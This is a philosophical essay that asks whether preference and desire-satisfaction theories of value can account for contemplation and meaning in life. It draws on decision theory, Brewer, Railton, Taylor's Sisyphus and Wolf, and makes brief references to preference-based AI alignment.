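# Can preference satisfaction account for meaning, contemplation and shared purpose?

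## What preference models of value claim

A preference model of value represents what matters to a person as a ranking of options, from more to less preferred. A utility function turns the ranking into numbers by giving preferred options higher numbers. Economists use such models to predict what people will choose and to judge whether a policy leaves them better off. Many philosophers hold that a person's life goes well to the degree that they get what they want. Some artificial intelligence researchers use the same models to specify what a helpful machine should do. Critics object that some of what people care about most (a meaningful life, the contemplation of a painting, a purpose shared with others) is not a quantity of satisfied desire, and that preference models leave it out or spoil it. How far the objection holds depends on what people claim for the models, and those claims differ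 widely.

### Preference, desire and utility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, meaning a person's assessment of the value of one item relative to another. For example, a person can prefer going to the dentist over a week of toothache without liking either.

Authors disagree about what a preference is. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed to define preference by choice, so that taking the apple is all it means to prefer it. Others take a preference to be a liking. In *Preferences, Decision Theory, and Consequentialism*, the philosopher of economics Hausman (2012) rejects definitions by choice or by expected advantage. He takes a preference to be a total evaluation, one that weighs everything the person thinks relevant, and Hausman (2024), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, defends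 that reading against three critics. For example, a man might spend Sunday with a difficult aunt because he promised to. He prefers the visit to staying at home if a preference is a choice or a total evaluation, but he may prefer staying at home if a preference is a liking.

"Desire" is a looser word than "preference" because one can desire a single thing without comparing it to anything, though writers on well-being often use the two interchangeably. Heathwood's *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (2014) holds that a desire is fulfilled if and only if the desired state of affairs occurs, whether or not the person feels anything. A mother who wants her daughter's boat to reach harbour has what she wants when the boat ties up, even if nobody phones her for another hour. The relief she feels at the call is felt satisfaction, which is distinct from the fulfilment of her desire. Happier Lives Institute's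 *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) draws the same distinction using Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that gives its user any experience, indistinguishable from the real thing. Someone on the machine may be certain that she is writing a great novel, but her desire to write one has not been fulfilled.

A thing has final value, also called non-instrumental value, when it is valuable for its own sake rather than for what it leads to. Money is the usual example of something that lacks it. Philosophers use "well-being" to mean whatever is finally good for a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* uses the example of a Vermeer to distinguish well-being from other kinds of goodness. The painting's serenity is a good, but it is not good *for* the painting. Contemplating the serenity may be good for the viewer, but that contemplation is distinct from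 the serenity itself.

"Utility" has changed its meaning. For Jeremy Bentham and the early utilitarians, it had to do with pleasure, and a person preferred one thing to another because it gave more pleasure. Around 1900, Vilfredo Pareto argued that nobody could measure amounts of pleasure accurately and that social scientists should make do with rankings. The modern theory therefore starts with preferences, rather than explaining them by pleasure, and uses utility numbers to record them.

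### How the numbers are fixed

If a person can compare every pair in a finite set of options and never ranks them in a circle, numbers can represent the ranking, and any other numbers in the same order represent it equally well. These numbers are called ordinal utilities, and they cannot be meaningfully averaged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates this with two pairs of options, one with utilities 2 and 4, the other with 0 and 5. An even chance of getting either option has an average utility of 3 for the first pair and 2.5 for the second. Changing the 5 to 10 keeps the options in the same order but raises the second average to 5, so the second pair now has the higher average even though the person's preferences haven't changed.

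Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, used gambles to determine the distances between options. In the encyclopedia's example, a traveller likes Amsterdam least, Bangkok better and Cardiff best. We offer her either Bangkok for certain or a lottery that sends her to Cardiff if she wins and Amsterdam if she loses, and adjust the chance of winning until she is indifferent between the two offers. If that chance is three in four, and we set the utility of Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, then Bangkok has the same utility as the lottery, which is 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4. If she were indifferent at a one-in-ten chance, Bangkok's utility would be 0.1, barely above Amsterdam's. The two end points are arbitrary, as they are on a thermometer, but once they are chosen, her attitude to the gamble determines Bangkok's utility. With Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, the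 three-in-four chance would put Bangkok at 4.

The calculation takes for granted that she values a lottery at its expected utility, meaning the utilities of the prizes, each multiplied by its probability and then added up. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that this follows if her preferences meet four conditions, or axioms:

- Completeness. Of any two options she prefers one, or else finds them equally good. No pair leaves her without a verdict.
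- Transitivity. If she finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, she finds C at least as good as A.
- Continuity. When three options run from worst to best, some gamble between the worst and the best is exactly as good to her as the one in the middle.
- Independence. If she finds B at least as good as A, then putting B in the place of A inside a lottery, with everything else in the lottery unchanged, never makes the lottery worse in her eyes.

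The standard defence of transitivity is the money pump. A stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a dealer ten cents for each swap and end with the stamp she started with and thirty cents less. People accept a small risk of death for ten dollars when they cross a road to pick up a ten-dollar note, so continuity is more plausible than it seems when one asks them whether they would risk their lives for that sum. Completeness has fewer defenders. Many philosophers think that rationality governs the judgements a person has but does not require her to have one about every pair of options. Some of the hardest cases for both completeness and continuity involve friendship and things people hold sacred.

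Independence has a famous counterexample, which Maurice Allais published in 1953. In one version, people choose between $2,400 for certain and a lottery with 100 tickets, of which 33 pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. Most take the certain sum. They then choose between a lottery that pays $2,400 on 34 of 100 tickets and one that pays $2,500 on 33, with nothing on the rest, and many choose the $2,500 lottery. No utility function yields both choices. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, the first choice implies that 0.34 times the utility of $2,400 exceeds 0.33 times the utility of $2,500, and the second choice implies the reverse. Yet the people who choose this way have a reason that does not sound foolish. They can say that losing when they could have had the money for certain is worse than losing a lottery they were likely to lose.

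A defender can accommodate that reason by describing the outcomes more finely. "Nothing, after turning down a certain $2,400" becomes a different outcome from plain "nothing", with a lower utility, and the contradiction disappears. But a defender can always do this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges, in its discussion of rational desire, that if a suitable description can make any pattern of choice coherent, the theory sets no standard that someone could fail to meet. Some theorists respond by limiting which differences between outcomes a person may reasonably care about. Others accept this consequence and use the theory to organise a description of what someone believes and wants.

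Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences over lotteries satisfy the four axioms if and only if she ranks all lotteries by the expected value of some utility function. That function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. A coherent person can therefore be described as maximising utility, but utility need not be a feeling she has or a thing she is after. A nurse whose preferences satisfy the axioms may care about her patients and her garden and have never thought about utility; the function represents how she ranks outcomes for them. It has no absolute level, because it is built only from comparisons, and it contains no information about why she ranks outcomes as she does.

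### Three claims that share the vocabulary

Of the preference models, the formal theory of choice makes the most modest claim. It holds that coherent preferences can be represented numerically and, in its normative form, that a rational person's preferences ought to be coherent. Stefánsson observes in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk* that neoclassical economists use the theory to explain, predict and prescribe choices under risk. It places almost no limit on what the preferences are about, so a saint and a miser can satisfy its axioms equally well.

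The desire-satisfaction theory of well-being is a claim about what makes a life good for the person living it. As Heathwood states it, getting what they want is good in itself for people, and the stronger the desire, the greater the benefit. The theory usually counts only what people want for its own sake. Someone who wants snow in the mountains only for the skiing gains nothing from the snow if they have to cancel the trip. Desire theorists also have to decide how satisfactions combine into a good life, and Derek Parfit used an imaginary drug to show a problem with simply adding them up. The drug is free, always available and gives no pleasure, but anyone who starts taking it wakes each morning with a very strong desire for more. Since the desire can always be met, addiction adds a large satisfaction to every day, which the additive view counts in its favour. The alternative is to ask which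 whole life the person most wants to lead, and few people want the addict's.

The formal theory of preference is distinct from the desire theory of well-being, though the two are easily confused because both use the terms of preference and maximising. As Amartya Sen argued in the 1970s, people's preferences depend partly on how others fare, on their own views on justice, and on their loyalty to traditions and commitments. A woman who gives up a career to nurse her brother may be choosing the option she ranks highest and still be worse off for it. So if preference means whatever guides choice, satisfying it cannot be the same as being well off. A desire theorist has to say which preferences count towards well-being, and the formal theory does not help with that.

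Preference utilitarianism adds an ethical claim. Utilitarians hold that the one moral requirement is to maximise total well-being, and preference utilitarians take well-being to be the satisfaction of preferences. Adding up satisfaction across people requires a way to compare their scales, which the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not provide. Two travellers may both put Amsterdam at 0, Bangkok at 3/4 and Cardiff at 1, while for one of them the range runs from living hell to a dream come true and for the other from bad to quite bad. Their rankings do not reveal this difference, so a utilitarian who wants to weigh one traveller's holiday against the other's needs a further assumption about how the scales compare. One can also accept the desire theory but reject utilitarianism, because rights or equality limit what may be done to increase the total.

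"Preferentism" originally meant the desire theory. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) extend the term to cover the assumptions in AI research that human behaviour approximately maximises a utility function, that rational agency consists in maximising expected utility, and that an AI system should satisfy the preferences of its user or, where it serves many people, their aggregate preferences. Stuart Russell's proposal for machines that learn what people prefer falls under this broader use. The assumptions draw on both the formal theory and the ethics, so an objection to one may not apply to the others.

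### Why people find it attractive

Preference models appeal partly because they are neutral between ways of life. In the short essay *Preference Satisfaction and the Good*, Philips, a critic of the view, describes preference satisfaction as a default that people adopt when they lose hope of ranking truth, beauty, honour, friendship and tranquillity against each other. Everyone wants their preferences satisfied, whatever else they disagree about, and the game of pushpin may count for as much as poetry.

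Resistance to paternalism is a related but distinct reason for favoring preference models. The economist John Harsanyi's principle of preference autonomy holds that, in deciding what is good for someone, "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences". In *Individual preferences and social justice*, de Vita finds this answer disturbing but grants that it remains immensely influential. It draws on a widely shared thought, which the philosopher Peter Railton expressed by saying that what is good for a person must have some connection with what she would find compelling or attractive, at least if she were rational and aware. It is hard to believe that we benefit someone by giving her things that will never appeal to her. As an argument against paternalism, though, this proves less than it seems to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a theory of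 well-being has no direct moral implications, so someone could hold a highly élitist view of the good life and still strictly oppose forcing it on anyone.

Preference satisfaction appealed to economists because of its precision. Pleasure is inside people's heads and hard to compare, whereas choices can be observed, ranked and set against sums of money. Philips doubts that this precision extends to the things that matter. He compares a gardener who has few desires and satisfies most of them with a city professional who satisfies many more desires but a smaller share of hers. Which of them is better off depends on whether one counts the ratio or the surplus, and he finds nothing in the theory to settle that, or even to say how to count desires. This is a good objection to adding up satisfactions. It is weaker against a desire theorist who looks to preferences between whole lives, because that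 theorist doesn't have to count desires. But the theorist does need people to have such preferences, and Philips thinks that most of us want a shifting balance of goods that we find out by living.

Heathwood's last argument is the most important for the question of meaning and contemplation. A desire theorist can say that knowledge and friendship seem good in their own right, independent of anyone's attitude, because nearly everyone wants them. Heathwood thinks that if someone had no interest in them at all, it is at least as plausible that they would do that person no good as that they would. If he is right, pointing to a noble good and saying "this is more than a desire" does not refute the theory, because our desire for it may be what makes it good for us.

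### Three charges

The complaint that preference models reduce the higher goods to satisfied desire conflates three objections. A good can pose no problem for these models under one objection but a serious problem under another.

The charge of *representation* is that no utility function can encode the good. In its strict form, the charge is that some preferences violate the axioms. A person who will not rank a friend against a sum of money, or will not accept any gamble that puts the friend at risk, has preferences that do not fit on a single scale. In a looser form, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences fail to capture the "thick" content of human values. Thick concepts, such as courage and kindness, describe and evaluate at once. A defender can reply that options may be described in any way, so "keeping faith with a friend" can be ranked along with everything else. This preserves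 the ranking but leaves out the reasons for it, which the standard theory cannot express. Whether that omission matters depends on what the function is for. The reasons may not be needed to forecast tomorrow's choices, but they probably are needed to advise a person whose circumstances have changed.

The charge of *explanation* is that desire theorists have the order backwards. We want to write a great novel because we think it a good thing to do, rather than thinking it good because it would satisfy a want. Aristotle held that "desire is consequent on opinion rather than opinion on desire", and Philips models his own version on Plato's *Euthyphro*, in which Socrates asks whether the gods love what is holy because it is holy or whether it is holy because they love it. Spinoza held the opposite view, that we deem a thing good because we desire it. The charge counts against the desire theory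 of well-being and an ethics built on that theory, but it doesn't challenge the mathematics, and someone who uses preferences only to predict choices can accept it in full. It also challenges desire theorists who deal with foolish wants by counting only idealised preferences, the ones a person would have if informed and free of errors of reasoning. Philips asks why information should improve a preference unless there was something for the preference to get right.

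The charge of *guidance* concerns what happens when somebody uses a preference model's number to decide what to do. Hedonists have long known a version of this problem as the paradox of hedonism. A reader who keeps checking how much pleasure a book is giving him cannot lose himself in it, and so gets less pleasure. Friendship, contemplation and shared purpose might suffer in the same way when someone sets out to maximise them. Defenders of the formal theory can reply that it describes a pattern in a person's preferences and does not require her to deliberate by calculating. Desire theorists can likewise reply that a theory of what makes life good is not a method for achieving it. These replies are of little use to a planner who scores policies by satisfied preferences, or to the designer of a machine that maximises a reward function (a rule that scores each step of its behaviour), because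 both have made the number their target and neither protects what it leaves out.

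## Contemplation: an activity valued for itself

A woman spends an hour after supper on Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers. Multiplying together the primes on any finite list and adding one gives a number that leaves a remainder of one when divided by any prime on the list. That number must therefore have a prime factor missing from the list, so no finite list of primes is complete. She has known the theorem since school, and she has no exam to sit and nobody to teach, but she tries the proof on short lists and goes back over the step that adds one. Someone else might spend the same hour on a string quartet, and neither of them would produce anything by it.

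In *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle distinguishes ends that are activities from ends that are products separate from the activity, as a ship is the end of shipbuilding and health the end of medicine. Where there is a separate product, he thinks it is by nature better than the work that makes it. In the tenth book, he argues that only contemplation seems to be loved for its own sake, because nothing arises from it apart from the contemplating. The same passage, in a translation headed *Whether Pleasure or Contemplation is the Highest Good*, also compares the wise person with the just one. A just person needs other people to treat justly, whereas a wise person can contemplate alone, even if fellow-workers might help.

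That last argument shows only that if contemplation is good at all, it must be good in itself. Drumming one's fingers on a table produces nothing either, and that doesn't make it good. Aristotle's reason for thinking contemplation good comes from his account of happiness, which he restates at the start of the chapter *Of the speculative life as happiness in the highest sense*. Happiness, he says, is the exercise of the highest virtue, which belongs to the part of us that apprehends "things noble and divine". The word "alone" is also too strong, since a doctor can love practising medicine for its own sake and still want her patients to recover. A desire theorist can accept nearly all of this, since the woman's hour with Euclid is a clear example of something wanted for its own sake.

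Kieran Setiya's book *Midlife* (2017) draws a related contrast between "telic" and "atelic" activities. According to Times Higher Education's *Midlife*, a review of the book, telic activities (from *telos*, the Greek for end) aim at a terminal state, as publishing an article or walking home does, while atelic ones, such as going for a walk, have no such end and are valuable in themselves. In a 2014 essay quoted in *The Meaning of Life; or, How to Avoid the Midlife Crisis*, Setiya argued that a finished project can no longer give a life purpose, so someone who pursues a goal is using up a good thing, "as if you were trying to make friends for the sake of saying goodbye". His remedy, according to MIT News' *How philosophy can solve your midlife crisis*, is to make more room for atelic activities.

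The desire to publish an article ends once the article is published, but the desire to be thinking about primes can continue while it is being satisfied. On Heathwood's definition, a desire is fulfilled when the desired state occurs, and a state can go on occurring. The woman has what she wants at ten past eight, and at twenty to nine she still has it and still wants it. So an activity without an end point poses no special difficulty for a desire theorist, who can count the whole hour as fulfilled desire. Setiya's distinction between activities with and without an end point also cuts across Aristotle's distinction between activities valued for themselves and those valued for something else. People jog, which has no end point, purely for their blood pressure, and they do jigsaws for the sake of finishing them.

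### What she wants

This answer assumes that her desire is a desire *that* something be the case, namely that she be thinking about the proof. The philosopher Talbot Brewer rejected the assumption in a book of 2009. The review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, *The Retrieval of Ethics*, which shares the book's title, lists the three "dogmas of desire" that he opposes:

- A desire is an attitude to a proposition, a desire that such-and-such occur.
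- To have that desire is to be disposed to act in ways calculated to make the proposition true.
- Any action has a rationalising explanation that pairs a desire of this kind with a belief.

Together they support what Brewer calls the world-making conception of agency, the view that every action gets its point from the state of affairs it is meant to bring about.

Brewer's counterexamples are what he calls dialectical activities. A person does not fully grasp the value of such an activity at the outset, but each time she engages in it she learns more about the goods it contains, and so about what doing it well would be. Brewer finds this pattern in Augustine and Gregory of Nyssa, Christian thinkers who held that God always exceeds what the person longing for him can take in. He also finds it, without the theology, in friendship, conversation, philosophy and art.

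The hour with Euclid has this structure. Suppose the woman begins with the common misreading that multiplying the primes and adding one always produces a new prime. She tries 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13 and gets 30,031, which is 59 × 509. The proof still holds, because neither factor was on her list, but it doesn't work the way she thought, and her idea of what understanding it involves has changed. She already knew the proposition it proves when she opened the book, but at eight o'clock she could not have described what she would value in the proof at nine. Brewer (2011), in *Talbot Brewer Responds*, says that reflection aims at an active understanding of the world and our place in it, because even a large amount of propositional knowledge can be trivial.

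Brewer concludes that a desire like hers is for the activity itself, seen in the light of its ideals, and is not a wish to make a known proposition true. In his own example, to want to philosophise is to feel "the appeal, the tug, of philosophy's constitutive ideals". The desire usually leads her to make it true that she is reading or conversing, but he thinks that anyone who takes that state of affairs to be what she desires has confused the expression of the desire with its object.

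The preference theorist can reply that a desire for the activity itself may still be a desire that something be the case, even if the person cannot spell out what. Someone halfway through a detective story wants to know who did it, though she cannot say which fact she wants to learn. Similarly, the woman can want to understand whatever there is to understand in the proof. So Brewer's conclusion does not follow just because the object of her desire is obscure.

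The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews raises a different difficulty. If love of philosophy gives someone a desire to write a paper, writing the paper fulfils that desire. But if actions could only express desires, as laughter expresses joy, it would be hard to see how anyone could fulfil a desire or fail to. The reviewer suggests that Brewer has described love for an ideal but not the desires that come from that love.

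That division seems right. A preference model can represent the woman's wish to spend tonight on Euclid, because the wish compares one possible evening with others. Her love of number theory explains that wish but is not itself a ranking. The comparison with the detective story is imperfect, though, because the story's reader knows all along what would count as an answer, while the woman's standard changes as she reads. Her ranking at nine may differ from the one she would have given at eight. The change is small over an hour, but it matters more for someone who is spending years acquiring a value.

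### The man who turns on radios

A desire theorist has to claim both that the woman wants her hour and that her wanting it is what makes it good for her. Warren Quinn's 1993 example challenges the second claim. He describes a man in a state that leads him to try to turn on any radio he sees is off, though he does not want to hear music, news or anything else. Smithies and Weiss, in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, add that this is not a reflex. The man will enter a room because he believes there are radios in it, but will stay out if he believes they are wired up with explosives. Quinn thought that the man's state might explain what he does but "does not make the act sensible".

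Smithies and Weiss agree, and they offer an argument where Quinn relied on intuition. They are concerned with reasons that bear on what it is rational for someone to do, given his information. They argue that a person has such a reason only if reflection could make it rational for him to believe that he has one. The radio man reflects and finds nothing to be said for turning on radios. He doesn't feel like listening, and he doesn't enjoy working the switch. He could learn of his disposition only by observing his own behaviour, and the fact that he keeps doing something does not count in favour of doing it.

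To an onlooker, the radio man resembles the woman with Euclid. Each crosses a room to do something with no further aim and gives up other things to do it. If preference is simply choice, as Samuelson proposed, they have the same kind of preference, and a machine that learned what people value by watching them would have trouble telling the two apart. But if preference is a total evaluation, as Hausman holds, the radio man may have no preference here, because he has not evaluated anything.

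The example is strong evidence that a bare disposition to act gives no reason to act. It also counts against the corresponding view of well-being, because it is hard to believe that the man's life goes a little better with every radio. This is a further step, since Smithies and Weiss argue only about reasons. A desire theorist has to say what the man lacks. Quinn's answer, which Brewer takes up, is that to desire something is to see it as good in some way. Accepting this is a large concession for a desire theorist, because the good that the person sees, rather than the desire, now seems to provide the justification. Smithies and Weiss answer instead that the man lacks feeling. On their view, to desire something is to be disposed to feel attracted to it, and the attraction gives a person a reason because of what it is like to feel it. They conclude that the radio man has no desire to turn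 on radios, and that desires, properly understood, do provide reasons.

The woman feels drawn to the proof and also thinks it worth her attention, so her case does not immediately favour either answer. Considering what would happen if she changed her mind about the proof helps to separate them. In *How to Use the Paradox of Hedonism*, Dietz (2021) imagines someone obsessed with beating a video game who realises that beating it doesn't matter. If her passion continued unchanged, he says, she would be irrational. Tastes in ice cream seem different, since people want chocolate without supposing that it has some merit strawberry lacks. The woman's interest is closer to the gamer's. If she came to think that Euclid's proof was a mere trick, she would expect her interest to fade and think it right that it did.

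Her desire therefore depends on a judgement about the proof. This doesn't establish that the proof has a value independent of all desire, because her judgement may rest on other things that attract her, such as economy or surprise. The objection about explanation succeeds if desire is only a disposition to choose. It remains unsettled if desire is felt attraction, but a theorist who holds that view must still explain why her attraction should depend on her opinion of the proof when a liking for chocolate depends on no such opinion.

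### Writing the activity into the outcome

A utility function can still represent her preferences that evening. Suppose a friend offers her twenty pounds to spend the hour on Euclid, and she declines the money but studies Euclid anyway. If the only outcomes are "the proof" and "the proof plus twenty pounds", she seems to prefer having less money, which is odd if she otherwise prefers having more. The preference theorist replies that outcomes can include activities, motives and how someone does something. "Studying the proof for its own sake" and "studying the proof for pay" are then different outcomes, and she ranks the first higher.

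Decision theorists make this move often. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, retells Amartya Sen's example of a guest who chooses one of two pieces of fruit and leaves the other for the host. The guest takes a big apple over an orange, an orange over a small apple, and, out of politeness, the small apple over the big one. These choices form a cycle, which disappears once the description includes politeness.

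The philosopher John Broome asked how far this can go. His character Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because cities bore him, and would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because staying at home would then be cowardly. Splitting "home" in two removes the circle. From best to worst, his ranking is now:

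1. home, having turned down Rome
2. Rome
3. mountaineering
4. home, having turned down the mountains

Maurice's explanation is sensible, but redescribing outcomes can make cyclic preferences transitive even without one, so transitivity rules nothing out unless redescription is restricted. Filipović (2024) gives the general method in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the method replaces A with two outcomes, "A when the alternative is B" and "A when the alternative is C". Ranking the first at the top and the second at the bottom makes the preferences transitive, whatever A, B and C are. Filipović's example is Herb, an investor who cares only about the return on his money, yet prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat. The method makes Herb as coherent as Maurice. It would do the same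 for the stamp collector who paid a dealer thirty cents to get her own stamp back, even though she would still have lost the money.

Broome's remedy is to count two outcomes as different only when they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Cowardice plausibly passes this test, and Herb's changing moods do not. But the test requires a judgement about what is worth caring about, which the followers of Hume who wanted rationality to require only consistency had hoped to avoid. Filipović also doubts that anyone can apply the test in less obvious cases. For example, Maurice might feel silly turning down the mountains and then watching a documentary about them at home. Whether that silliness counts as a relevant difference depends on whether his preference is rational, which the test was supposed to settle.

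James Dreier tried to defend the Humean position by appealing to Maurice's own attitudes. If Maurice cares that staying at home would mean refusing the mountains, he should prefer "home, having turned down Rome" to mountaineering. Nobody could offer him that choice, so we can only find out by asking him. Mamou objects with a second character, Mauricette. She prefers mountaineering to home because she loves skiing, and Rome to mountaineering because she loves the city. But she prefers home to Rome, because Rome makes her homesick when she knows she could have stayed. Her circular preferences make as much sense as Maurice's, yet she fails Dreier's test because she would still rather ski than stay at home. Dreier could test every such imaginary comparison, but Mamou thinks this would put an implausible burden on anyone who has to choose.

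The two critics draw different conclusions. Mamou holds that standard decision theory assumes a description containing everything relevant to the person, and does not address whether that description is legitimate. Filipović suggests leaving the outcomes as they are and accepting that rationality requires transitivity in some domains but not others.

The preference theorist does not need this kind of rescue to account for contemplation, because the woman's preferences are not circular. She prefers Euclid to a film and a film to her tax return, and adding her motive to the description explains why she refused the twenty pounds. If a modeller adds the motive beforehand, it implies that she should also refuse a larger sum, and a pill that would give her the memory of the hour without the hour itself. Those predictions could turn out false. A modeller who instead invents a new outcome after each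 surprising choice can fit anything she does, and so cannot predict what she will do.

The strict form of the objection about representation therefore fails here. The looser form, that a ranking omits the content of what people value, is stronger. The modeller had to learn from her that her motive mattered, because he could not have derived it from the axioms. The number he assigns to "the proof, for its own sake" also does not show why 30,031 interested her.

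### The standard and the thought

Describing the outcome more finely does not help a person who uses the ranking to decide what to do. If the woman sets out to achieve "studying the proof for its own sake" because it comes top of her list, she is attending to her list rather than the proof. Railton (1984), in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, describes a similar problem in a marriage. John takes wonderful care of his wife, Anne. When a friend praises him, he explains that people should help where they are especially well placed to, and that he knows her needs better than anyone. Anne might reasonably be hurt, because she had hoped that he did it partly for her sake. Railton thinks that giving more weight to the value of not being alienated would be "too little too late". The problem is how John looks at his marriage, and giving him another value to consider doesn't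 change that.

Railton's solution separates the standard for judging whether a life is good from the thoughts that guide the person living it. *The Alienation Objection* describes Railton's sophisticated consequentialist as someone who is committed to leading an objectively consequentialist life but not especially concerned to think like a consequentialist. Railton first applies the idea to happiness. A husband can act for his wife's sake while knowing that the marriage makes him happy and that he would consider leaving if it proved over time to be inconsistent with his happiness.

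Railton argues that someone with such a condition in the background can still value his wife for her own sake, because "strength is not the same as structure". A parent can be committed to both a spouse and a child, although at most one of these commitments can win when they conflict. Something is an end in itself for a person if it gives her reasons that do not derive from some other concern, even if other reasons can outweigh them. The woman's reason for turning the page is the next step of the proof. She would put the book down if her child cried, or give up these evenings if they made her miserable year after year, but she need not think of either possibility while she reads.

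Dietz's article poses the hardest test for this reply. Divided attention is one explanation of the paradox of hedonism, but Dietz develops a deeper one that goes back to Joseph Butler in 1726. If pleasure comes from satisfying desires, someone who wants only pleasure has no other desire whose satisfaction could please him. Desire theorists face the same problem even without any assumption about pleasure. If a person wanted only the satisfaction of her desires, nothing would count as satisfying them. This would be true even if she were perfectly rational and had unlimited powers of attention.

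So the woman has to want the proof. But suppose she also believes that satisfied desire is the only thing desirable for its own sake. Dietz argues that a rational person will not keep desiring something for its own sake if she believes it isn't desirable for its own sake. Similarly, it would be strange for a medical student who thought surgery was the only desirable specialty to want to become a dermatologist. If he is right, a reflective person's belief in this standard will weaken the desires she needs in order to meet it.

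A follower of Railton can answer that a theory may be true even if believing it harms people. Dietz prefers to reformulate the theory, in what he calls the backgrounding move. On this version, the good thing for the woman is the hour with the proof, which she desires, rather than the satisfaction of her desire. Her desire is only the condition that makes the hour good for her. She can therefore believe the theory and still think the hour desirable for its own sake. The move also answers the complaint that desire theorists reduce contemplation to a quantity of satisfied desire, since they now count the contemplation itself as good. It does not answer the objection about explanation, because the hour is still good for her only because she wants it.

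With that repair, Railton's reply defeats the charge of guidance against desire theory as a standard for judging lives. The reply doesn't extend to people who also use the standard as their method. Suppose a library's managers want satisfied readers, so they send an attendant round every ten minutes to ask each reader for a score out of ten. The scores might be honest, but the interruptions would stop anyone from working through a proof. The managers could instead ask once a year and keep the rooms quiet in between, but they would first have to know that readers need quiet. They could learn that by talking to readers or by reading there themselves, but not from a score out of ten.

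## Sisyphus made content: desire and meaning in life

The woman reading Euclid wants something that most people would agree is worth an hour. But desire theory in its simple form makes no exception for desires whose objects seem worthless. Philosophers who write about meaning in life test the theory on Sisyphus, whom the gods of Greek myth condemned to roll a stone up a hill for ever. Each time he gets it to the top, it rolls back down.

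In *The Meaning of Life*, the last chapter of his book *Good and Evil* (1970), the American philosopher Richard Taylor argues that Sisyphus's life is meaningless because nothing comes of his work. Making the work easier wouldn't help, because a Sisyphus who carried a pebble up the hill without strain would lead just as pointless a life. Giving him a different stone each time wouldn't help either. But if the stones stayed at the top and became part of a beautiful and lasting temple, his work would have a point. Taylor concludes that an activity is meaningful when it leads to some more or less lasting end.

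Taylor then changes the story. Out of perverse mercy, the gods put a substance in Sisyphus's veins that makes him want to roll stones. As soon as one stone reaches the top he is restless to roll another, and the gods have promised that he can go on for ever, so his one desire will always be met. Taylor at first insists that this adds "not the least shred of meaningfulness". The stone still rolls back, and the substance, rather than reason, has reconciled Sisyphus to his fate, yet his life now has a meaning *for him*.

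Taylor then argues that this is the only kind of meaning anyone could want. He imagines a Sisyphus who hates the work but longs for the temple, and who finishes it after ages of labour. Sisyphus then has eternity to look at it and nothing left to do, and Taylor thinks he would be infinitely bored. If people came back to a farm they had built and saw it in ruins, they might ask what the point had been. They had no need to ask while they were building, because their wills were in the work. Taylor concludes that the meaning of life comes from within us.

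The argument from boredom compares endless work that Sisyphus wants with endless idleness that he doesn't want, so it isn't a fair test of whether the temple matters. Suppose instead that he loves building temples, builds one after another, and they stay up. He has everything the drugged stone-roller has, and his work also produces something. If that life seems better, the result matters as well as the will. Taylor later changed his own answer, arguing in *The Meaning of Life (III)* that lives are meaningful only if they are creative, which a life of rolling a stone is not.

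What the drug does also matters. Taylor calls its effect a compulsive impulse, which makes Sisyphus sound like the man who turns on radios, but he adds that it seems to Sisyphus that he has entered heaven. Like Smithies and Weiss, Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, distinguishes genuine attraction from a mere disposition to act. If only attraction counts towards well-being, a Sisyphus who is merely driven up the hill gains nothing from the drug, and the desire theorist faces a difficult case only if Sisyphus loves the work.

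### Loving what is worth loving

The philosopher Susan Wolf takes up that case in *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters* (Wolf 2007), lectures that became a book in 2010. She starts from motives that are neither selfish nor dutiful. When she stays up all night sewing a butterfly costume for her daughter, she does it out of love, not because she thinks losing the sleep is good for her or because a moral rule requires it. People can love philosophy, the cello or a garden in a similar way, drawn by a value they see in the thing itself.

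Love of this kind can go wrong, as when a teenager signs over his trust fund to a cult. Wolf therefore holds that meaning arises "when subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness", so a life is meaningful to the extent that the person is actively and lovingly engaged in projects of worth. On this view, the drugged Sisyphus falls short because the work he loves is worthless. Wolf thinks the same of a man who lives to copy out *War and Peace* by hand and a woman whose life centers on her goldfish.

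Wolf imagines a version in which Sisyphus's work does have worth because the rolling stone, unknown to him, scares away vultures that would otherwise attack a nearby community. He is now both fulfilled and useful, but since he neither knows nor cares about the vultures, his life seems no more meaningful than before. So for a life to be meaningful, the person has to love the thing that has worth, and it isn't enough for the life to contain some of each.

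Wolf also argues that the drug leaves Sisyphus worse off in at least one respect. She can think of only two ways in which someone could find stone-rolling fulfilling. Either the drug makes him see something in it that isn't there, or it dulls his mind so that he no longer notices that the work is futile. She finds delusion the more plausible explanation because she thinks that finding something fulfilling partly involves seeing it as good. Eating a perfectly ripe peach can be intensely pleasurable, but people wouldn't naturally call it fulfilling.

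A defender of Taylor can suggest a third possibility, that Sisyphus loves rolling stones as some people love swimming lengths, for the rhythm and the physical effort. He believes nothing false about it, and his mind is as sharp as ever. The charge of delusion works only if he thinks he is accomplishing something. Wolf could answer that he feels pleasure rather than fulfilment, but then her claim that stone-rolling cannot fulfil a clear-headed person rests largely on how she uses the word "fulfilment".

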